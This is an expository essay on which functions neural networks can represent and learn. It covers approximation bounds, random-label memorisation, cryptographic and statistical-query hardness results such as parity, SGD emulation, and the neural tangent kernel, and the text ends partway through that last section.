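# Which functions neural networks actually learn, and why the real world is learnable

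## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A two-layer network has one hidden layer between input and output, and a three-layer network has two.

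Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers on a set of examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error on them changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Each setting of a neural network's weights gives one function, and a large network can represent a huge variety of functions, most of them useless. Yet training on photographs, speech or text tends to find functions that also work on inputs outside the training set. Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical description of the functions that training finds, and they don't know exactly which property of photographs, speech and text lets one general method succeed on all of them. These two questions are related because a method can succeed only where the functions it finds resemble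 the rules that the data follow.

### Learning from examples

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) formalises the standard setting, supervised learning, as follows. An unknown probability distribution D generates pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The learner receives m pairs drawn independently from D and returns a function h. The empirical error of h is the fraction of those m pairs that it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a new pair from D wrong. The aim is low true risk, but the learner can compute only the empirical error. In the simplest case the labels follow an exact rule, the target function, which the learner tries to recover.

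The hypothesis class H is the set of functions from which the learner picks its answer. A learner learns H if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, there is a number m such that, given m examples from any distribution D, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a function whose risk is within ε of the best in H. The smallest such m is the sample complexity. Theorems about networks usually state it as a power of d, the number of input coordinates.

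Classical theory ties sample complexity to the richness of H. For two-way classification, richness is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in H can label in every possible way. If it is finite, then on a large enough sample the empirical error of every function in H is close to its true risk, so the learner can safely pick whichever function fits best. But a small class may contain no good function, so choosing H means making an assumption about the target. This choice is one form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one function over another that fits the data equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction bias, which excludes functions from H, from a preference bias, which ranks the functions inside it.

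### Enough data and enough time

Data are often a weaker constraint than one might expect. Suppose H is finite and contains the target. A function with true risk above ε agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Adding up over all of H, a learner that returns any function consistent with

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples has risk at most ε, except with probability δ. Now let H be the set of functions computed by programs 10,000 bits long. Then ln|H| is about 6,931, and with ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives roughly 694,000 examples. That is little more than half the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. So a modest dataset would pin down any rule that a 10,000-bit program can express. The trouble is finding the program, since there are 2^10,000 candidates to search.

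The useful notion is therefore efficient learnability, which also limits computation. The learner's running time, and hence the number of examples it reads, may grow only polynomially in d, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm learns every efficiently computable function in this sense.

In improper learning, the learner may output a function from outside the class of targets, which can make an infeasible problem easy. For example, suppose each target is an OR of three ANDs of yes/no variables. Finding a formula of this form that fits the data is computationally hard in general, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. But any such formula can be multiplied out into an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or their negations. With d variables, there are only about d³ possible clauses. The learner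 can start with all of them, remove every clause that is false on some positive example, and output the AND of the rest. This function predicts well, though it may not be an OR of three ANDs.

Networks nearly always learn improperly, meaning that the function they learn need not belong to the class of target functions. In a theorem of Amit Daniely, for example, the targets are hierarchies of simple threshold functions, but the learner outputs a residual network, a deep network whose layers add corrections to a running signal. "Which functions do networks learn?" can therefore mean which targets a network can match or which functions training produces, and the two agree only up to the permitted error.

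### Represent, reach, prefer

The functions that a network can represent are those given by some setting of its weights. That set depends on the architecture alone.

The functions that training can reach are those SGD arrives at from its usual random starting point with a feasible amount of data and computation. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that an optimisation method may only ever converge on a strict subset of the nominal class. The effective class is the part that a given network reaches under a given training procedure and data distribution, and it can be much smaller than the nominal class. In *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a post on approximation theory, Jesse Hoogland points to fractal-like functions that deep networks can express compactly but do not learn in practice. He also cites Hanin and Rolnick, who found that trained ReLU networks, which compute functions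 made of flat pieces, have far fewer pieces than the architecture allows.

Finally, there are the functions that training tends to find among those that fit the examples equally well. A linear model with more weights than examples is the simplest case. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, but SGD started at zero can move only along linear combinations of the training inputs, so if it reaches an exact fit, it is the one with the smallest norm. This bias comes from the algorithm and its starting point, without anyone building it into the model.

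### What networks can represent

The best-known theorem about neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, concerns only representation. Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989 that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε > 0, some two-layer network with sigmoidal units stays within ε of that function everywhere in the region. Later proofs extend the theorem to other units, including ReLU.

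The universal approximation theorem does little to answer the question. Weierstrass proved the same property for polynomials in 1885, and Hoogland observes that the theorem does not distinguish networks from any other sufficiently rich family of functions, including lookup tables. It also puts no limit on the number of hidden units and gives no reason to think training would find the right weights.

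Approximating every function in a broad class can take a very large number of units. In *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation*, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) studied functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order r are bounded, where a larger r means a smoother function. Any method that describes these functions by parameters that vary continuously with the function needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters to guarantee error ε on all of them.

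To sketch the argument, divide the unit cube into k^d small cells and put a smooth bump in each, of height about k^(−r), the tallest that the bound on derivatives allows. Multiplying each bump by its own scaling factor between −1 and 1 gives a family of functions with k^d independent scaling factors. If the method has fewer than k^d parameters, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that it assigns the same parameters to some function f in the family and to −f, where f has at least one bump at full height. The method then produces the same output for both functions, so its error on one of them is at least the height of that bump, about k^(−r). Getting the error below ε therefore takes about ε^(−d/r) parameters, which is the number of cells of side ε^(1/r).

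With ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the bound is 10^d, up to a constant that depends on d and r. For d = 10 that is ten billion parameters. For d = 100 it is 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 coordinates. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. The amount of data needed grows in the same way, because a learner cannot determine which way the bump in a cell points without an example from that cell, so it needs examples from most of the cells. The growth disappears only if smoothness increases along with dimension. For example, with r = d the exponent is 1 and the bound drops to about 10.

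Networks do about as well as any method can on this class. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) reports an upper bound by Mhaskar for two-layer networks that has the same order as the lower bound, ε^(−d/r). For ReLU networks, the construction in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. The difficulty therefore comes from the size of the class, and a better architecture would not remove it under the same conditions.

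The lower bound on the number of weights depends on the condition that parameters vary continuously with the target. In one dimension with r = 1, *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* also gives a construction that fits the architecture to the target and needs only order 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, fewer than the order 1/ε required under continuity. *Dimension independent bounds for general shallow networks* (2019) claims more broadly that the usual smoothness classes escape the curse altogether when the choice of parameters need not be continuous. *Optimal Neural Network Approximation for High-Dimensional Continuous Functions* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which a network with a specially designed activation function approximates any continuous function with a number of parameters that grows only linearly in d. How much of the curse remains without continuity seems to depend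 on the network, since the survey *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also lists lower bounds that hold however the parameters are chosen.

These workarounds probably matter little for training. Describing a smooth function to accuracy ε still takes about ε^(−d/r) bits, so if there are only a few parameters, they must be specified to an enormous number of digits. Gradient descent also relies on small changes to the parameters. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that a single parameter can trace a curve that passes close to every function in a class, but the slightest change in that parameter then produces a large change in the output, which makes it impossible to fit to a given function.

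If we assume nothing about the target, not even smoothness, learning is hopeless. By the no free lunch theorem (Wolpert, 1996), which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, all learners have the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target. For yes/no labels, this is because exactly half of the functions that agree with the training data give "yes" on any particular new input. With d binary inputs there are 2^(2^d) possible yes/no functions, so singling out one of them takes 2^d bits, or about 10^236 bits for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels. Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must rely on features common to all the datasets on which it succeeds, but the theorem doesn't identify those features.

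### Fitting random labels

Classical theory could still apply if training reached only a small enough part of what a network can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

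| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, four-layer | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, two-layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

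The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and necessarily scored at chance on the test images. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, with test accuracy of 0.11%. The networks also fitted the training data when the images were replaced with random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, so the networks still learned from the remaining signal while memorising the rest.

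This rules out several explanations for the 85.75% test accuracy. Rademacher complexity, a relative of the VC dimension, measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so the bound it gives on true risk is too loose to be informative, as is the bound from the VC dimension. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the run that generalises from the run that does not. Explicit regularisation also explains little, since cropping and weight decay together raised the Inception network's accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The one exception to the general pattern was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

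Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions, which makes the memorising less surprising. They project the points onto a line on which no two coincide, then place one kink of the network's output just before each point. Each kink affects only the points after it, so one can set the weights one at a time to fit each label in turn. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 coordinates each, 2n + d is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

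The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that optimisation succeeds whether or not there is anything to learn, so a proof that SGD drives the training error to zero may not explain why the trained network generalises.

The experiment leaves open any explanation that takes the data into account. A network that memorises random labels fits 50,000 training points without learning a rule. With true labels, the network could also fit the training points with a function that is just as arbitrary everywhere else, but training does not produce one. Either real targets are special, or training favours particular functions among those that fit the data. Most likely both are true, and the functions that training favours resemble the real targets.

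### Who poses the problem, and what would count as an answer

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, wants learning algorithms that are computationally feasible and come with provable guarantees for a rich hypothesis class. Existing guarantees cover limited classes, such as environments with a small number of states. Hardness results rule out some large classes, such as all short programs with a fixed polynomial limit on running time. She infers that there should be a class between these that is "small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful". She considers the existence of such a class the simplest explanation for why deep learning can solve diverse problems with simple, general-purpose algorithms. She claims only speculations about what the class contains.

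This is an inference from practical success, and it could be true but uninformative, because "whatever SGD on a large network can learn" is already a class of the required kind. A useful answer has to describe the class without mentioning training, so that someone could judge whether a new problem belongs to it.

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, sets the goal of proving that gradient-based algorithms efficiently learn a class of models "sufficiently rich to capture reality". In his account, the field began with hardness results and no provably learnable models, then obtained proofs for linear models and later for simple nonlinear ones, which he thinks are insufficient to explain what deep learning does in practice. Theorems can establish that a class is learnable but not that it captures reality, so Daniely supports the second claim with examples from vision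 and an argument about how people label things. Every later proposal also combines these two claims, and a strong proof of learnability can easily make readers too confident that the class captures reality.

Hoogland thinks that classical theory went wrong by studying learning in "too much generality". Bounds that must hold for every continuous or every smooth target come out exponential, so he proposes dividing the targets into natural subclasses and the models into learnable ones. He acknowledges that most of the functions for which theorists can prove an advantage of deep networks over shallow ones are too specific to represent real tasks, and that the claim that they capture something real rests on "opportunistic assumptions". His position is still close to Daniely's, since both want a better class of functions.

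Simon and colleagues propose a theory of "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would describe training through coarse statistics and aim to predict average behaviour accurately instead of giving worst-case bounds. One measurable regularity they cite is that the final error of large networks falls as a power law in computation, data and network size. Another is that, in training on the full dataset with step size η, the steepest curvature of the error surface typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. Neither law identifies the function the network has learned, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the power-law exponents in advance across realistic settings.

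The two approaches overlap. Simon and colleagues accept that it is unclear how training selects a good function from such a large set. Their open problems include finding a theory of natural data and deciding whether networks minimise some precise notion of complexity. They also reply to the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning by saying it needs both. But they expect the answers to come from studying training closely, while Kosoy and Daniely would start from a class and prove that it is learnable. The choice between them depends largely on the purpose of the theory. A power law can forecast the error of the next, larger model on the same kind of data, but it doesn't show whether a new kind of task is learnable. A polynomial-time guarantee could settle that question for every target in its class and still be far too loose to predict how well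 a real network will perform.

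## Why worst-case theory says training should fail

Any class of target functions that explains why training succeeds must leave out some that small networks can compute. Cryptography relies on functions that are quick to compute but nobody can predict from examples, and a network of moderate size can compute them.

### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP, but nearly all modern cryptography assumes they exist.

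Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a family of pseudorandom functions. The family has one function F_k for each n-bit key k, and F_k maps an n-bit input to a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) in polynomial time. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish F_k from a function whose values are independent coin flips, even if it can query the function at any input.

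Now suppose that an efficient learner, given m examples of F_k at random inputs, returned a function that is right on 75% of new inputs. Someone could then use the learner to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Ask for the unknown function's values at m random inputs and give them to the learner.
2. Compare the learner's predictions with the unknown function's values at a few hundred new random inputs.
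3. If the unknown function is F_k, about 75% of the predictions are right. If it is truly random, its value at a new input has nothing to do with the examples, so only about half are right. A new input repeats an old one with probability at most m/2^n, which is negligible.

This test would distinguish F_k from a random function, which contradicts the definition. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict F_k. The argument holds however the learner works and whatever form its answer takes, so it also covers improper learning, larger networks and every efficient training method.

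Networks can nevertheless represent F_k. On inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU unit computes "a AND b" as ReLU(a + b − 1), and "NOT a" is 1 − a, so a network can copy any logic circuit gate by gate. Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network of size of order T² can express any yes/no function that a computer evaluates in T steps. Some setting of the weights therefore gives F_k, but no efficient procedure finds that setting or anything close to it.

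As with the 10,000-bit programs, the obstacle is the search, not a shortage of data. For a 128-bit key, by the same formula, about 9,300 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 99% confidence.

SGD therefore cannot always find the weights with the lowest training error. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that if it did, it would learn every efficiently computable function. They also cite Blum and Rivest's 1992 result that minimising the training error is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, on data labelled by such a network. Training a larger network might get around that obstacle, but it does not help with pseudorandom functions.

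### Statistical queries and the parity problem

Gradient descent also has trouble with some functions that other algorithms learn easily. The standard explanation uses the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In each round, a statistical query learner chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives some number within a tolerance τ of the average of Φ over the data distribution. It never sees individual examples. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries, and τ may shrink no faster than one over a polynomial.

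*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* describes how ordinary training fits this model. The queries are usually derivatives of the loss, and the answers are averages of these derivatives over a batch of examples. An average over t random examples has an error of about 1/√t, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to a batch of about 1/τ² examples.

The classic hard case is parity. The label is +1 if an even number of the bits in a hidden subset of the n input bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^n such functions, one for each subset. Each labelled example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns that indicate which bits belong to the subset, so Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from slightly more than n examples. Kearns proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that no efficient statistical query learner can learn parity.

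For gradient descent one can see the reason directly. Let p_w(x) be the network's output and h(x) the target parity, with x uniform over all n-bit strings. For squared loss, the gradient of the average loss is

E[(p_w(x) − h(x)) ∇p_w(x)] = E[p_w(x) ∇p_w(x)] − E[h(x) ∇p_w(x)].

Only the last term depends on the target. For a single weight w_j, it is the correlation between h and the function g_j(x) = ∂p_w(x)/∂w_j. Two different parities have zero correlation, because their product is itself a parity of at least one bit and so equals +1 and −1 equally often. The 2^n parities therefore behave like perpendicular unit vectors in the space of functions on n bits, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

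Σ_h (E[h(x) g_j(x)])² = E[g_j(x)²].

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of parities, 2^n, gives an average squared correlation of E[g_j(x)²]/2^n. Summing over all the weights shows that the variance of the gradient across parities is at most G²/2^n, where G² is the average squared length of ∇p_w(x). *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this bound for every architecture and any family of mutually uncorrelated targets, with the size of the family in place of 2^n.

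For n = 50, the variance is about 10^(−15) G², so the gradient typically differs from one parity to another by about 3 × 10^(−8) G, which is roughly the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Sampling noise in a batch of b examples is around G/√b, so a batch would need about 10^15 examples for the difference to be detectable above the noise.

When the tolerance is far larger than the signal, a learner makes almost no progress. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction G²/(τ² 2^n) of parities have a gradient further than τ from the average over all parities. With n = 50 and τ = G/1,000, that is fewer than one parity in a billion. For all the others, the learner may receive just the average, which doesn't help it tell them apart, so a million steps rule out less than a thousandth of the candidates.

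Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw the failure in practice at smaller sizes. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10n hidden units, more than enough to represent any parity, on random parities of increasing length. Around n = 30, accuracy was still at chance after any reasonable training time. They stress that the difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of bits determines the parity. If the designer knows in advance that the target is the parity of all n bits, a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

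The number of candidate subsets also matters. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so the variance for three-bit parities is about G²/19,600, which a moderately large batch can detect. There are about 1.3 × 10^14 ways to choose 25 bits, so the variance is far smaller. Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps and a little noise can learn random parities of k bits if and only if k stays bounded as n grows.

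### How small batches escape

The parity bound applies to gradients averaged over the whole distribution, or over batches large enough to approximate that average. A gradient computed from a single example contains detailed information about that example. Abbe and Sandon used this to show that SGD with a batch size of one can, in principle, match any efficient learning algorithm. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns a family of targets from polynomially many examples, then there is a polynomial-size network, with suitable initial weights, that SGD trains to nearly the same accuracy. SGD can learn parities this way, even with small errors in every update.

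The proof sets the initial weights so that the network is a circuit for the algorithm it emulates. Some weights act as memory, and the SGD updates carry out the algorithm's steps. The initial weights do not depend on which target the network has to learn.

Abbe and colleagues extended the result to larger batches and found that it depends on the precision ρ of the gradient calculation. In a batch of b examples, each example changes the average by about 1/b, so a sufficiently precise average still reveals individual examples. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can emulate any efficient learner. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than a statistical query learner. With 10 bits of precision, for example, the emulation works for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the statistical query limit applies to batches well above a million. The behavior between these sizes is unclear.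 Precision matters similarly for full-batch gradient descent, whose statistical query limit also depends on limited precision or noise.

These theorems describe what SGD could do on a network designed for the purpose. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which do not contain a circuit for Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to use SGD in place of the algorithm it emulates. They conclude only that proving a limit on deep learning requires further constraints, such as noise, large batches or random initial weights. They also prove that SGD fails on parities with enough random noise added to both the initial weights and the gradients, provided that the loss does not change too sharply with the weights. For purely random initial weights, they conjecture that training fails whenever the target has a negligible correlation with a typical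 random network.

Emulation doesn't help with pseudorandom functions either. It makes SGD as powerful as the best efficient learner, and no efficient learner can predict those.

### Small networks on well-behaved inputs

Parities of random bits may seem remote from photographs and sound, which consist of real numbers that vary smoothly. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that targets a small network can compute can remain hard to learn when only the inputs or only the network's weights look natural.

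For natural inputs, he studied targets of the form ψ(⟨w, x⟩), where ψ is a periodic function such as a cosine and w is an unknown vector. The inputs can follow many smooth distributions, including Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. Here too the gradient is almost the same for every target. Its variance over the direction of w shrinks exponentially as the dimension and the length of w grow. A longer w makes the target oscillate faster. The result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only gradient-based methods. These targets are single-index models, meaning that they depend on the input through only one direction, and the result shows that this alone does not make a target easy for gradient descent.

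Song and colleagues proved a related result for two-layer networks and a wider range of algorithms. Their targets are wave-like functions of the sum of a hidden subset of the n input coordinates, similar to parity but smooth. The coordinates are drawn independently from any log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on an interval. A network with s√n sigmoid units, up to a logarithmic factor, can compute such a target, where s measures how sharply each unit switches. But a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries if its queries do not vary too abruptly and each answer is only as accurate as an average over roughly s²n examples. In their experiments, SGD did no better than the best constant prediction once s√n passed a threshold, whatever architecture, learning rate or batch size they tried.

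In 2020, Goel and colleagues and Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that two-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs are hard to learn for correlational statistical query learners, even when the labels have no noise. These learners can ask only for averages of the form E[y g(x)], where y is the label and g is some function of the input x. Gradient descent on squared loss is such a learner because its gradient depends on the label only through averages of this form. With other losses, gradient descent may obtain information beyond these averages.

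The restriction to correlations matters because general statistical queries can be much more powerful when labels are real numbers. In an extreme example from Vempala and Wilmes, any two functions in a class agree on a random input with probability zero. A single labelled example then almost surely identifies the target, so a query can compute the first bit of the target's position in a list of the whole class. Every example gives the same bit, so averaging preserves it, and a few more queries reveal the remaining bits. This trick requires unlimited computation inside each query, but it rules out the usual way of proving a lower bound. Many researchers therefore thought that hardness for general statistical queries required noisy labels.

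In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Chen, Gollakota and colleagues got around this for three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs. They start with a parity and replace each input bit with the sign of a Gaussian number. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot compute a sign exactly near zero. They therefore make the network give a fixed output whenever any coordinate is too close to zero. All the networks in the family agree on those inputs, so the trick of Vempala and Wilmes no longer works. Daniely and Vardi gave the first construction of this kind, which needed two extra hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to one.

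Chen and colleagues conclude that any statistical query learner for three-layer ReLU networks of polynomial size on Gaussian inputs needs more than polynomially many queries, or unrealistically precise answers, to bring the squared error below some inverse polynomial in the input dimension. This bound is unconditional, but their result for arbitrary algorithms requires an assumption. If learning with rounding, a problem from lattice-based cryptography, takes more than quasipolynomial time, then no polynomial-time algorithm learns all such networks. They left open whether a similar result holds for arbitrary two-layer networks, since the known efficient algorithms for those all relied on further conditions on the weights.

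Learning is no easier with natural weights and unrestricted inputs. Shamir considered a sum of ReLU units, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, with weight vectors fixed in advance. These can be almost any linearly independent vectors, including random ones. He showed that no efficient algorithm can learn this target under every input distribution if its predictions are invariant, meaning they stay the same when the same invertible linear map is applied to all the inputs. Such a map can turn one set of weights into another, so an invariant algorithm that learned one target under every distribution would learn nearly all of them. It would also learn intersections of halfspaces (regions bounded by several flat surfaces), which is hard under standard assumptions. Plain gradient descent lacks this invariance, but gains it if one first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, a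 common preprocessing step.

Daniely and Vardi, in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, remove the restriction to invariant algorithms. They draw the first-layer weights of the same clipped network at random, for example from a normal or uniform distribution, and use only about log²(n) hidden units. They assume that it is hard to distinguish random K-SAT formulas, which are long lists of random logical constraints, from formulas with a solution. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm succeeds on every input distribution for most draws of the weights. So no property that random weights have with probability at least 0.9 is enough to guarantee efficient learning. They think such a result probably can't be based on P ≠ NP alone.

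The weak point of this result is that the learner must handle every input distribution, including one an adversary chooses after seeing the weights. Shallow networks with random weights could still be easy to learn when the inputs are Gaussian. Depth may change this, since Daniely and Vardi also cite proofs that random networks with more than about log(n) layers are hard for statistical query learners. Shamir concludes that explaining practical success will require carefully combining assumptions about the inputs and the target.

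### How far the results apply in practice

One popular explanation of why training works is that large networks have benign loss landscapes, meaning that gradient descent has no bad local minima to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this property can hold for hard targets too. The result is for tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the vectors from its branches using a function that is linear in each vector. These networks can compute every parity, so they can represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn in the statistical query sense. Yet for every target that a given tree tensor network can represent, each local minimum that satisfies a minimum-norm condition on the weights is a global minimum. From any setting of the weights that is not optimal, some path leads to a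 lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

In this model, training can stall at saddle points, where the loss is flat but some direction eventually leads down. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues find a saddle at a half-learned solution where the loss falls no faster than about r^(n/2) at distance r. With n = 50 and r = 0.1, that is around 10^(−25), far too small to guide gradient descent. Tree tensor networks are not ordinary neural networks, and these theorems concern the average loss over all inputs. But the theorems still undermine any account of training that relies on the absence of bad minima, because the same account would predict that parities are easy to learn. Shamir's periodic targets are further evidence against such accounts, since their loss can be nearly flat almost everywhere without having spurious minima.

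The gap between theory and practice may also exist because the standard definition of learning requires success on every input distribution, including those that no efficient process could generate. Photographs and sentences presumably come from processes that a computer could simulate in reasonable time. In *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues asked how much easier learning becomes if the learner only has to succeed on samplable distributions, meaning those that a polynomial-size circuit can generate from random bits.

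Learning can become exponentially easier when the inputs come from a distribution that can be sampled efficiently. The proof uses a large set H of inputs that is "evasive", meaning that an efficient sampler can produce a limited number of memorised members of H but almost never produces any others. The class to be learned contains every function that is zero outside H and arbitrary inside it. If the inputs can come from any distribution, a learner needs exponentially many examples, because the labels on H follow no pattern. On a samplable distribution, the learner can memorise the labels it sees and answer zero everywhere else, which takes only polynomially many examples and polynomial time.

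This result is unconditional, but most functions in the class are too complex for polynomial-size circuits to compute. For targets that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues use a pseudorandom function restricted to H, assuming that one-way functions exist and that some evasive set has an efficient membership test. The second assumption is a new conjecture.

Learning can still be hard when the inputs are easy to sample. Uniform random bits are trivial to sample, yet unrestricted pseudorandom functions are hard to learn on them, and so are parities for statistical query learners. Gaussian inputs are also easy to sample. The assumption that nature is an efficient process therefore rules out some contrived distributions, but it cannot fully explain why real tasks are learnable.

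Real data may also contain unlearnable parts even when training appears to succeed. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) considers models that assign probabilities to strings, as language models do. Suppose the data are n-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. Call their distribution D, and let U be the uniform distribution on n-bit strings. With a 128-bit seed and 1,000-bit outputs, an ideal model that had learned the generator would need only 128 bits to encode each string, while a model that assigned every string the same probability would need 1,000.

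Fortnow proves that any efficiently computable model μ that fits D at least as well as U does must itself be almost uniform. The proof compares two averages of the quantity

f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n,

which is the number of bits that μ needs to encode x, minus the number that the uniform model needs. Averaged over D, f is at most zero, because μ fits D at least as well as U does. Averaged over U, f equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of U from μ, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is never negative. But f is efficient to compute, and μ assigns no string an absurdly small probability, so f stays within polynomial limits. If its two averages differed noticeably, f would provide a way to distinguish D from U. The divergence must therefore be negligible. Without the condition on small probabilities, Fortnow still shows that μ is statistically close to uniform.

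A model can thus do no better than treat pseudorandom data as noise. Its loss is higher on that part of the data, but it can still predict the rest. Fortnow suggests that machine learning in general handles complex data by using probability to represent what it cannot compute. This fits with people judging a language model by whether its predictions are useful rather than by whether it has found the exact process behind every string.

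The theorem describes which models fit well but does not show that training can find them. Fortnow gives a case where training cannot. Suppose each data point is an encrypted message followed by the original, and every message is encrypted with the same secret key. A model with the key stored in its weights could decrypt the first half and predict the second perfectly, but learning those weights from the data would amount to breaking the cipher.

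Networks learn to recognise photographs and predict text with useful accuracy, so these tasks, with their actual inputs, are not among the worst cases. The hardness theorems do not explain what makes them different, because a class counts as hard if it contains one hard family of functions, and the proof gives no information about the other members. For example, parities of three bits and parities of 25 bits belong to the same class, and networks of similar size can compute both, but gradient descent can find only the three-bit ones. For parities, the number of relevant bits separates the easy cases from the hard ones. Nobody has derived a corresponding quantity for photographs or text from a hardness theorem.

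## Two-layer networks as function spaces

In each of two idealised settings, theorists have found a number, called a norm, that measures how difficult a function is for a two-layer network on real-valued inputs. It is comparable to the number of relevant bits in a parity. The best fit to the data is a function with the smallest norm among those that match the data. In the first setting, the network is so wide that its hidden units barely change during training. In the second, the hidden units can change freely, but the weights must stay small.

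### Linearising a wide network

Take a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where σ is the activation function and every weight starts as an independent standard Gaussian number. Let θ be the list of all the weights and θ₀ their starting values. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f collects the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, and its features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), do not change during training. A learner that combines fixed features linearly is a kernel method.

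Now run gradient descent on the squared loss over n examples, in very small steps. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, determines how much correcting the error at x_i moves the output at x. The equation holds for a network of any width, but K normally changes during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network of any depth become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function and stays there over any finite training time. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial weights. Their proof requires a twice differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU, but *Towards a Statistical Understanding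 of Neural Networks* (2024) describes later work that connects wide two-layer ReLU networks to this kernel.

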